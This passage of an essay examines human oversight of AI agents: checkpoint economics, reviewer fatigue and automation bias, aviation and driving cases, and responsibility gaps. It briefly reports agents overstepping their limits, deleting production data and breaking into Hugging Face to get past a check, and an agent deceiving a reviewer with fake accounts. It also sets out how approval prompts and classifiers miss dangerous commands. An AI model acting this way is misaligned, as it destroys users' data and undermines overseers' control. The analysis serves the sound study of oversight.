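One remedy is to check the outcome as well as the operations. Huang cites Google DeepMind's proposal that people delegate a task only if software can automatically verify the result. The publisher could have required that it always be able to restore a copy of every file that is at least a month old. A program could test this before each change, and would have allowed the first proposed change and blocked the second. Huang argues that without such a specification, the user has given the agent permission to act but has not defined its task.

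That standard would rule out a lot of useful work. A person who asks an agent to design an app often can't specify a good result until they see one. Huang's argument also fits some cases better than others. At Replit and PocketOS, a single deletion did most of the damage, so a checkpoint before it could have been enough if the reviewer had understood what the agent was about to delete. A running total would have been more useful in the invented refund case, where the loss came from 6,000 small payments.

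### When a checkpoint is worth its cost

Checkpoints take up people's time even when the action is harmless, so a company needs some way to decide where to put them. In the simplest calculation:

- **Benefit** = number of actions × share that are harmful × share of those the reviewer catches × loss averted per catch
- **Cost** = number of actions × cost per review

Suppose a repair company has an agent that orders spare parts. One order in 200 is wrong and costs the company £500. Reviewing an order takes a manager three minutes, which costs £1.50. These figures and those in the table are assumed.

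| | A: low volume | B: high volume, same attention | C: high volume, less attention | D: high volume, riskiest orders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders per month | 2,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Orders reviewed | 2,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful orders among them | 10 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Share the reviewers catch | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Harmful orders caught | 8 | 40 | 20 | 24 |
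| Loss averted | £4,000 | £20,000 | £10,000 | £12,000 |
| Cost of reviews | £3,000 | £15,000 | £15,000 | £3,000 |
| Net benefit | £1,000 | £5,000 | −£5,000 | £9,000 |

A checkpoint's benefit and cost both scale with the number of actions, so volume doesn't by itself affect whether the checkpoint is worthwhile. In this example, reviewers must catch at least 60% of harmful orders for the checkpoint to pay for itself, whether the company places a hundred orders or a million. Volume matters if it makes reviewers less effective. If their catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the checkpoint goes from saving £5,000 to losing £5,000. Reviewers may also spend less time on each order, which lowers the cost, so the company needs to measure both the catch rate and the review time.

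In the last column, the company reviews only the riskiest fifth of orders, and the reviewers catch more harmful orders than when they are overloaded with all 10,000. This depends on picking the risky orders reasonably well. Here the selected fifth contains 60% of the harmful ones. If it contained only 20%, as a random selection would, the reviewers would catch eight.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives a more general version of this rule, in which an agent should act alone only if its chance of being right exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the cost of human labour to the cost of an error. For the spare parts that threshold is 99.7%, so an agent that is right 99.5% of the time should ask. But the formula leaves out the cost of mistakes by the person. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes the errors that remain after review. If reviewers catch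 40% of mistakes, the threshold falls to 99.25%, and the same agent should act without asking.

Neither formula accounts for mistakes that spread. If an agent orders the wrong part and then schedules repairs around it, the first error makes the next actions harmful too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm per action grow as more actions go unreviewed. In its example, the expected harm from one action is a third of the cost of a review, so reviewing nothing would be cheapest if errors did not spread. When the model includes spread, reviewing about a fifth of actions is cheapest.

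### When reviewers catch less as the volume grows

An agent can easily produce five times as much work, which is usually more than its reviewers can read. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a careful reviewer can rationally choose to skim if the consequences of a missed defect seem remote.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated what this could do to an approval system for coding agents. He labelled 125 possible actions as safe, in need of approval, or dangerous enough to block. In his model, a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%.

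The system was safer when it sent the reviewer only some actions, chosen by a risk score, than when it sent all of them. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action let through 57% of those that needed stopping or approval, while sending 64% of actions let through 42%. With a capacity of 50, sending every action let through 39%, while sending 72%, the best choice, let through 22%.

Turan says this result follows from his assumption about fatigue and is not a finding about real people. He also chose many of the actions because they were hard to judge, so the percentages are probably worse than in ordinary work. The simulation shows that more human review can reduce safety under plausible conditions. To find where more review starts to reduce safety for an actual team, someone has to measure how many harmful actions its reviewers catch at different workloads.

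Until a company has such measurements, it should assume a conservative catch rate. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats a basic industrial alarm that relies on an operator's response as reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most. That means preventing at most 90% of the expected harm, in a setting where operators should have a defined response to each alarm. A manager who approves unfamiliar commands all day will probably do worse.

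A checkpoint on a rare, highly destructive action can be worthwhile even if the reviewer misses most mistakes. Suppose that 1% of an agent's requests to delete a storage volume are mistakes, that each mistake costs £50,000, and that the reviewer catches only one in five of them because the request's description of the volume is misleading. Each review would still prevent an average loss of £100 and cost a few pounds. The reviews would also take little of the reviewer's attention because such requests are rare.

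## Why people placed at intervention points often fail to act

Reviewers miss harmful actions mostly because the job itself is hard, so telling them to concentrate or replacing them with more careful people is unlikely to help much. Decades before anyone supervised an AI agent, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such jobs are hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

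People are bad at both monitoring a system and taking over when it fails. They cannot stay attentive when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills they no longer practise, and they need more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

Bainbridge also described a problem that practice cannot solve. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for judging which decisions are wrong. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". At most, operators can judge whether a decision looks acceptable overall.

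Her paper is an argument, with no experiment of its own, but other researchers have measured most of the problems she described.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial, one step each second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half-hour the pointer jumped two steps, and they had to respond. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three.

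Bainbridge cites this research for her claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her claim goes further than Mackworth's results, since his observers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps in the second hour. But those jumps came every two or three minutes on average, while someone who supervises a coding agent may wait weeks for a dangerous command.

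Reviewers can miss more mistakes when mistakes are rare, even if they have just started work. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people learned to expect nothing and gave up searching sooner. A reviewer who sees one mistaken deletion in every hundred requests may do the same.

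### Automation bias

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students performed a simulated flying task with completely reliable gauges. Half also had a computer aid that told them when to act, and the researchers had warned them that the aid could be wrong.

When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation that contradicted the gauges, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

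In a laboratory study, students with an imperfect aid were worse at noticing events the aid missed than students with no aid, because they had stopped checking the gauges themselves. This is troubling for anyone designing a checkpoint. The students had little at stake, but Mosier and colleagues found similar errors among professional pilots in 1998.

### Losing track and losing practice

A person taking over from a machine needs to know what it has been doing and what is likely to happen next. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly take over from automation doesn't have that time, and neither does a programmer who returns to an agent after an hour and finds a question to answer.

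Skills also fade, though not all at the same rate. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

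A similar problem may already affect doctors who use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When doctors worked without the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients could explain some of the fall.

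Programmers have described worrying that coding agents weaken their skills. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". A reviewer needs those same skills to find a mistake in an agent's code.

### How long people need to take over

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in driving simulators. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to respond when they had to take control.

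Times varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These times are averages for groups of drivers, so individuals must vary more. Drivers were slower when holding a device such as a phone, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. A driver whose car has behaved perfectly for months has had no such practice, so the experiments may overstate how quickly people would take over on the road.

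Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* that 26 drivers under no time pressure took from about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control. At 70 mph, a car travels half a mile in 26 seconds.

If designers allow only the average time drivers need to take over, many drivers will have too little. A driver who responds quickly may still respond badly, because they can grab the wheel before understanding what is wrong.

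### Tesla drivers and Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was using it near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned across his path. Neither he nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph, and he died.

Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip. Wang and colleagues note that Brown had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, about 1%. The car gave him seven visual and six audible warnings to hold the wheel, and he took 16 seconds on average to respond. He had used Autopilot regularly for months and had posted videos praising it.

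Brown had time to act. Investigators' estimates of how long he could have seen the truck range from seven to about ten seconds, much longer than the average takeover takes in experiments. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to Brown's inattention, which it said resulted from relying too much on the automation. It also faulted Autopilot's design for letting him go so long without paying attention.

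In March 2018, Walter Huang was killed when his Tesla steered into a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for 34 seconds of the final minute, but not in the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that he had probably been playing a game on his phone. Keeping his hands on the wheel would not necessarily have saved him, because a driver can do that without watching the road. A sensor in the steering wheel can't detect where the driver is looking.

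The NTSB asked Tesla in 2017 to find a better way to detect whether drivers were paying attention, and in 2020 it called the company's response unacceptable. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to change Autopilot's warnings and controls through a software update. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The agency had examined 109 Autopilot crashes with enough data to show when the hazard came into view, and in 59 of them an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact.

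Crash records include only the occasions when supervision failed. For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman and colleagues (2019) instead filmed drivers in 21 Teslas and studied nearly 19,000 moments when the drivers switched back to manual driving. They concluded that these drivers generally stayed alert enough to deal with difficult situations. The drivers were early enthusiasts who knew about the cameras, so they may have been unusually careful. But the study is a good reason not to assume that everyone who uses such a system stops watching the road.

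### The pilots in Boeing's safety assessment

MCAS, software on Boeing's 737 MAX, could push the plane's nose down by moving part of the tail. It relied on a single sensor. False readings triggered it repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing had considered that its MCAS software might activate by mistake, and counted on the pilots to correct it. It assumed they would recognise the problem within one second and respond within another three, in line with Federal Aviation Administration guidance. But MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet* points out that the pilots' manual did not mention the software. Boeing initially blamed foreign pilots for the crashes.

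Boeing ran simulator tests, but they left out much of what the pilots would face. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reported that the tests reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. On the real flights, that failure also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, and the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first.

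Boeing had evidence that pilots might not respond to unwanted MCAS activation within the four seconds it assumed. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee.

The day before the first crash, the same fault occurred on the same plane, and another crew regained control by switching off the motor that moved the tail. A third, off-duty pilot in the cockpit reportedly helped them find the solution. He was not flying the plane, so he may have had more attention to spare for the problem.

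### How people supervise AI agents

Many people stop approving an agent's actions one by one as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing harm was not one of the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented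 it. Anthropic also used its own model to classify the reasons.

Users can remove checkpoints less visibly through their settings. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

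*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt had not given them enough information. For example, a prompt might show a short, ordinary-looking setup command but not what the script behind it does, so even a careful user couldn't make a sensible decision.

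Some reviewers appear to check less as they do more reviews. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in their last tenth of reviews than in their first.

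Approval of the agents' code rose while approval of code written by people in the same projects fell, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, since the reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and they had no measure of code quality. Even in their last tenth of reviews, reviewers approved only 42% of the agents' submissions, so most were not approving everything.

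### Whether reviewers catch an agent's errors

An experiment with planted errors avoids this problem, because the researchers know which actions are harmful. Anthropic paid a research vendor to recruit 1,053 testers for a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with one asking to run a clearly dangerous command, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in its auto mode.

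| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier caught 89%. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' result. They blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so they missed most of the commands even at the start.

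These testers would also have added little as a second layer of defence. They caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding them to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' and the classifier's errors had been independent, the share would have been about 90.5%.

Anthropic sells the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read each prompt than someone protecting their own company's database. The comparison also leaves out how often the testers and the classifier would have blocked harmless commands. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation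 of Anthropic's separate claims about protection against hidden malicious instructions.

In a smaller experiment, people missed defects even though they were trying to check the work. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes visibly failed those checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident. They ran general checks that could not expose the fault, or saw evidence of it and misread it. Recording that someone looked at the code, or asking how confident they were, would therefore not show that they had reviewed it effectively.

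Outside such experiments, reviewers may not agree on what they should catch. Turan had several people judge the risk of the actions in his simulation, and they agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52). *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. At work, people can ask a colleague, run the program or come back to the problem the next day.

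### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

An oversight rule may do harm if people often can't do what it requires. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions made entirely by a computer, some require that officials be free to overrule it, and others require oversight to be "meaningful", for instance through explanations or training for officials. Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require.

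Green argues that policies requiring human oversight make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. A government can answer doubts about an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by promising that an official will check each decision. The public feels safer than it should, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who approved the decision. Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. A democratic body would review their case before the agency uses the system.

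Two cases fit this argument well. Officials at the Dutch benefits office did not know why the model had selected an application, and Michigan's investigators had to apply the same rules as the computer.

More recent rules have not fully solved the problem. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias, but knowing about a bias does not remove it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly criticises governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do but including little about whether they realistically can.

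Green does not propose removing people, and his argument is weaker as a case for doing so. Under Robodebt, the Australian government removed the staff investigations that could have shown that an averaged income was wrong.

### When human oversight helps

People do sometimes stop a system from causing harm. In the AI Security Institute's tests, an agent created fake accounts to support code it was trying to get into an open-source project, but a human reviewer challenged the code. Unlike someone clicking through an agent's prompts, the reviewer had not delegated the work to the agent, was examining a specific proposal, and could ask questions before accepting anything. We can't infer from one such case how many reviewers the agent would have fooled.

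Broader evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were more likely to overrule the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records.

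*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This supports Bainbridge's point about the impossible task and suggests that a reviewer can become less useful as the system improves, unless the reviewer has information the system lacks.

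The form of the question also affects whether people act. Claude Code users were ready to reject whole plans, so they were evidently making decisions, though not necessarily the right ones. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did much better when a failed check gave them something to investigate.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations test their reviewers by mixing known failures into the approval requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch under a normal workload. It also says reviewers need the authority to stop an agent and reverse its actions, and that people should keep making some decisions themselves to maintain their skills.

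Bainbridge warned in 1983 that if engineers deliberately made a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, the operators would stop trusting it. A company that plants harmful test requests can largely avoid this problem by telling reviewers that some requests are tests and revealing each one after they have answered. The tests would also make harmful requests less rare, which should help reviewers find the real ones if the baggage-screening results carry over.

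## The accountability gaps that recur across cases

Five accountability gaps recur across the cases, and one failure can involve several of them. For example, a reviewer who misses a harmful command is easy to blame, even if the job was close to impossible. After other failures, it is hard to find anyone to blame, or the people in charge can't explain what happened.

### Behaviour that nobody could foresee

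In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that a machine that learns can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He started from the common view that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they knew about and could control. The maker of an ordinary machine decides what it will do. But when a machine learns from experience, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a new situation. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap.

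Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, seems to fit this argument. It began posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages within 24 hours, as Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) recount in *From Incidents to Insights*. Microsoft's staff had not written those messages and could not have listed them beforehand.

But people can be responsible for a harm without foreseeing its details, just as a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite without knowing who the victim would be. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote afterwards that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the particular attack users made. Microsoft had therefore foreseen the general danger, and whether it did enough to guard against it is an ordinary question of negligence.

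Matthias's argument is stronger when a system does something nobody has seen before. Few people would have predicted that OpenAI's test agents would break into Hugging Face to get past a check that did not exist. But OpenAI's staff had a clear warning two weeks before the break-in, which weakens that excuse. Once a failure is public, other companies can foresee it too. A company that now gives a coding agent unrestricted access to its live data cannot credibly claim that a deletion was unforeseeable.

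### Moral crumple zones

People sometimes blame a failure on someone who had very little control over it. In her 2019 article "Moral Crumple Zones", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, she argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

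One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was closed and reduced the emergency cooling. Many early accounts blamed the operators, although the panel had misled them.

The Tempe crash is a less clear example, because the operator was streaming a television programme. Prosecutors charged only her, and CIGI's *Who Is Responsible When Autonomous Systems Fail?* (2020) questioned whether she alone should answer for the death when Uber had built the system and Arizona had allowed the tests.

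Experiments suggest that people judge drivers more harshly than the machines they share control with when both err. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) described imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. If only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. If both did, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient about defects in automated cars.

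It is unfair to blame a driver for a crash if they had no realistic chance to act. Yet Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) found in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* that people tend to hold drivers primarily responsible even then.

However, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers. People may blame the machine less mainly when there is also a person to blame. Whom the press blames also varies. Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crashes in one group of incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), and noticed that journalists tended to blame the company when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked emergency vehicle.

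The idea of a crumple zone can also excuse operators who were at fault. An investigator can guard against this by asking the same questions that help to find an intervention point, such as what the operator could see. At Three Mile Island, the operators could not see that the valve was open. In Tempe, the operator could have seen Herzberg by watching the road, so she deserves some of the blame. But she becomes a crumple zone if blaming her spares Uber from answering for its own decisions.

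### Many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, because teams write software and often build it from parts others wrote.

Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes how an employee at a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails. The AI's instructions contained an error, and within six hours more than 18,000 customers had received false notices about refunds or cancelled orders. The story comes from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, and she did not name the retailer.

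If the story is accurate, the employee wrote faulty instructions. But everyone involved could blame someone else, because a manager presumably approved the project, someone connected the AI to the live email system, and a vendor supplied a tool that could send thousands of messages unchecked.

Business leaders disagree about who should answer for serious errors by AI agents. In 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School surveyed more than 1,000 of them. Entrepreneur reports that about a quarter held the employee who used the agent responsible, about a quarter chose the employee's manager, and about a quarter chose the company's risk team. Roughly one in ten chose the vendor, and a similar number did not know.

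A bank with a large risk team and a shop without one could sensibly answer differently, so these answers do not prove that people inside any one company disagree. But *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese news report from Báo Hà Tĩnh that draws on Bloomberg, says that senior leaders most often told Jeremy Korst, who co-wrote the study, that they had never thought about the question. It also says that 48% of the managers surveyed let AI do work that a person must approve before it takes effect. If nobody has decided in advance who is accountable, that person is an obvious candidate for the crumple zone.

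The wording of the question matters too. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI, in which respondents could say that responsibility is shared, and 34% did. Another 23% chose the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee. Saying that responsibility is shared does not establish who has to phone the 18,000 customers.

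Companies can make the problem worse by how they describe their agents. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* reports a Boston University experiment with managers whose companies had already made AI agents a formal part of the organisation. Calling the system an "AI employee" instead of a tool reduced the share of accountability that these managers assigned to the manager by about nine percentage points. It increased the system's share by about eight points, which leaves no one accountable for that share because a program cannot be accountable.

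Companies also respond to criticism by shifting blame to others, and Richards and colleagues give two examples. When journalists accused Sports Illustrated of publishing articles by fake AI-generated authors, its publisher said a supplier had assured it that people wrote the articles. After a hospital found that software for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer said its customers could adjust the model.

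Several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, as when two people push a car off a cliff together. A company can also assign responsibility by role, for example by making one manager answerable for the limits on an agent, regardless of who wrote its instructions. This works best when the people involved can see what is happening. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of harm may be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and the developers of other applications, so no single organisation sees them all. An organisation can still be at fault for not arranging to receive the information it needs.

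### Systems that the people in charge cannot explain

A person may accept responsibility for a decision but be unable to say why the system made it. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) examines this problem in medicine. Suppose software recommends against further tests and the patient turns out to have cancer. The doctor knows what the software recommended but not why, and its developers may be able to describe how they trained it but not explain that recommendation. Similarly, nobody told officials at the Dutch benefits office why the model had given a family a high risk score.

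One objection is that people can answer for using a system without explaining every step inside it. Doctors used general anaesthetics for generations before anyone understood well how they worked, because there was good evidence that they worked. A hospital can likewise explain how it tested diagnostic software, which patients it left out of the tests, and what it told doctors to do when they disagreed with the result. If it can't, the fault lies in its decision to use the software.

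That reply is less helpful to the patient, who wants to know what went wrong in their own case. Lang and colleagues propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility, even for errors that are not strictly their fault. This could help a lot if it comes with compensation and an honest inquiry, but without them it may be little more than an apology.

### Victims with nobody to turn to

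In 2023, girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that AI-generated nude images of them were circulating among students. According to Richards and colleagues, the police opened an investigation but had no images to examine. The school said it had addressed the deletion of the images, and its principal promised to teach students about the dangers. One 14-year-old believed that more than 30 girls were affected. She and her mother complained that victims had no legal recourse.

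Somebody chose to make the images and was responsible for them, so this is not a gap in Matthias's sense. But the victims could not prove who it was, and the law was unclear about what a court could do. Richards and colleagues add that some "hands" can obscure others, as when social media platforms hide the people behind such images by letting users post under false names.

The student started a charity and lobbied in Washington for new legislation. New Jersey committed to drafting a law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. The lack of recourse seems to have motivated much of this response, but a law passed afterwards does little for the girls whose images had already spread.

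### Who responds after an AI failure

Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents in AIID, with 4,743 associated reports, to find out how often anyone publicly answers for a failure. The database's editors had marked 163 reports, attached to 48 incidents, as responses. The editors define a response as an official public statement from a party allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system, but the researchers found that only five of the 163 reports met that definition.

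Most of the rest recorded what victims, campaigners or lawmakers had said. Others quoted a company's reply to a journalist or regulator. Even in the official responses, companies said they intended to learn but did not say what they had learned or would do differently.

The researchers conclude that having an identifiable responsible party does not lead to more accountability. Incidents in which one organisation had both developed and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. Those in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses.

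These figures support that conclusion only weakly. An unknown developer cannot issue an official statement, so the responses in that group came from other people. They show that the public demanded action, not that a responsible party explained its conduct. The fall from 45% to 33% is also based on only 48 incidents and could be due to chance.

In seven of the incidents that drew a response, a large technology company had both built and run the system, and its users were harmed. In three of these, officials held the company to account, partly by using existing trade and data laws. In the other four, the company mostly took minor steps, such as issuing a statement or temporarily disabling a feature. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay offended users, but when it had harmed another organisation, it opened an official inquiry within a month. Two cases are too few to show that companies treat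 organisations better than individuals, though it would not be surprising, since an organisation can more easily afford lawyers.

### Four gaps instead of one

Much of the disagreement about responsibility gaps arises because people use "responsibility" to mean different things. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates four meanings, each of which can have its own gap. The examples here come from cases already discussed.

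| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed | A new kind of failure that neither developer nor deployer had reason to expect |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their conduct to the people it affected | A Dutch official who could not tell parents why the model had selected them |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a system to the public or an oversight body | The Australian departments that withheld and misdescribed legal advice on Robodebt |
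| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing the harm is their job, and are able and willing to do it | Uber's test group, which had no dedicated safety manager |

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Dismissing an employee may satisfy people who want someone to blame, but it does not explain the failure to the victims or give anyone the job of preventing the next one.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that these gaps can occur with systems that don't learn. Robodebt supports this claim. Anyone could have predicted what its formula would do, so Matthias's argument does not apply, but it still took years to establish which officials had done wrong. The causes were organisational and legal rather than technical.

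### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to close the gaps by keeping systems under "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics wanted people to remain responsible for decisions to kill. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops this idea into a philosophical account with two conditions.

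The **tracking** condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, so its behaviour should change when those reasons change. A delivery robot that keeps to its route when an ambulance needs to pass fails this condition, even if it follows its program perfectly.

The **tracing** condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral understanding of what it does. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, explains that this person can be anywhere in the system's design history or its use. An employee who is named on a form but does not understand the system would not count.

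The PocketOS deletion failed both conditions. The agent did not respond to the most important reason in the situation, that car-rental businesses needed the data. Crane and Railway's engineers each had only part of the necessary understanding. Crane knew he was using an agent but not that the key in his files could delete everything, and the engineers knew what Railway's keys could do but not that an agent would find this one.

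Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A spending limit chosen by someone who understands the agent may give people more control than a stream of approval requests. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* similarly warns that involving a person does not guarantee effective control, particularly if the system works far faster than people can.

Tracking is also difficult because designers must decide whose reasons count. When a benefits office wants to recover money and a parent wants a fair hearing, a system could track the office's reasons closely and still treat the parent unjustly. Under the philosophical account, designers should look for the morally relevant reasons, but they may disagree about which ones those are.

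Researchers have not settled on a standard test either. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the healthcare literature, found 17 records that mentioned tracing and 12 that mentioned tracking, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential. So a company cannot yet certify a product against these two conditions, though they are useful for spotting weaknesses in a design.

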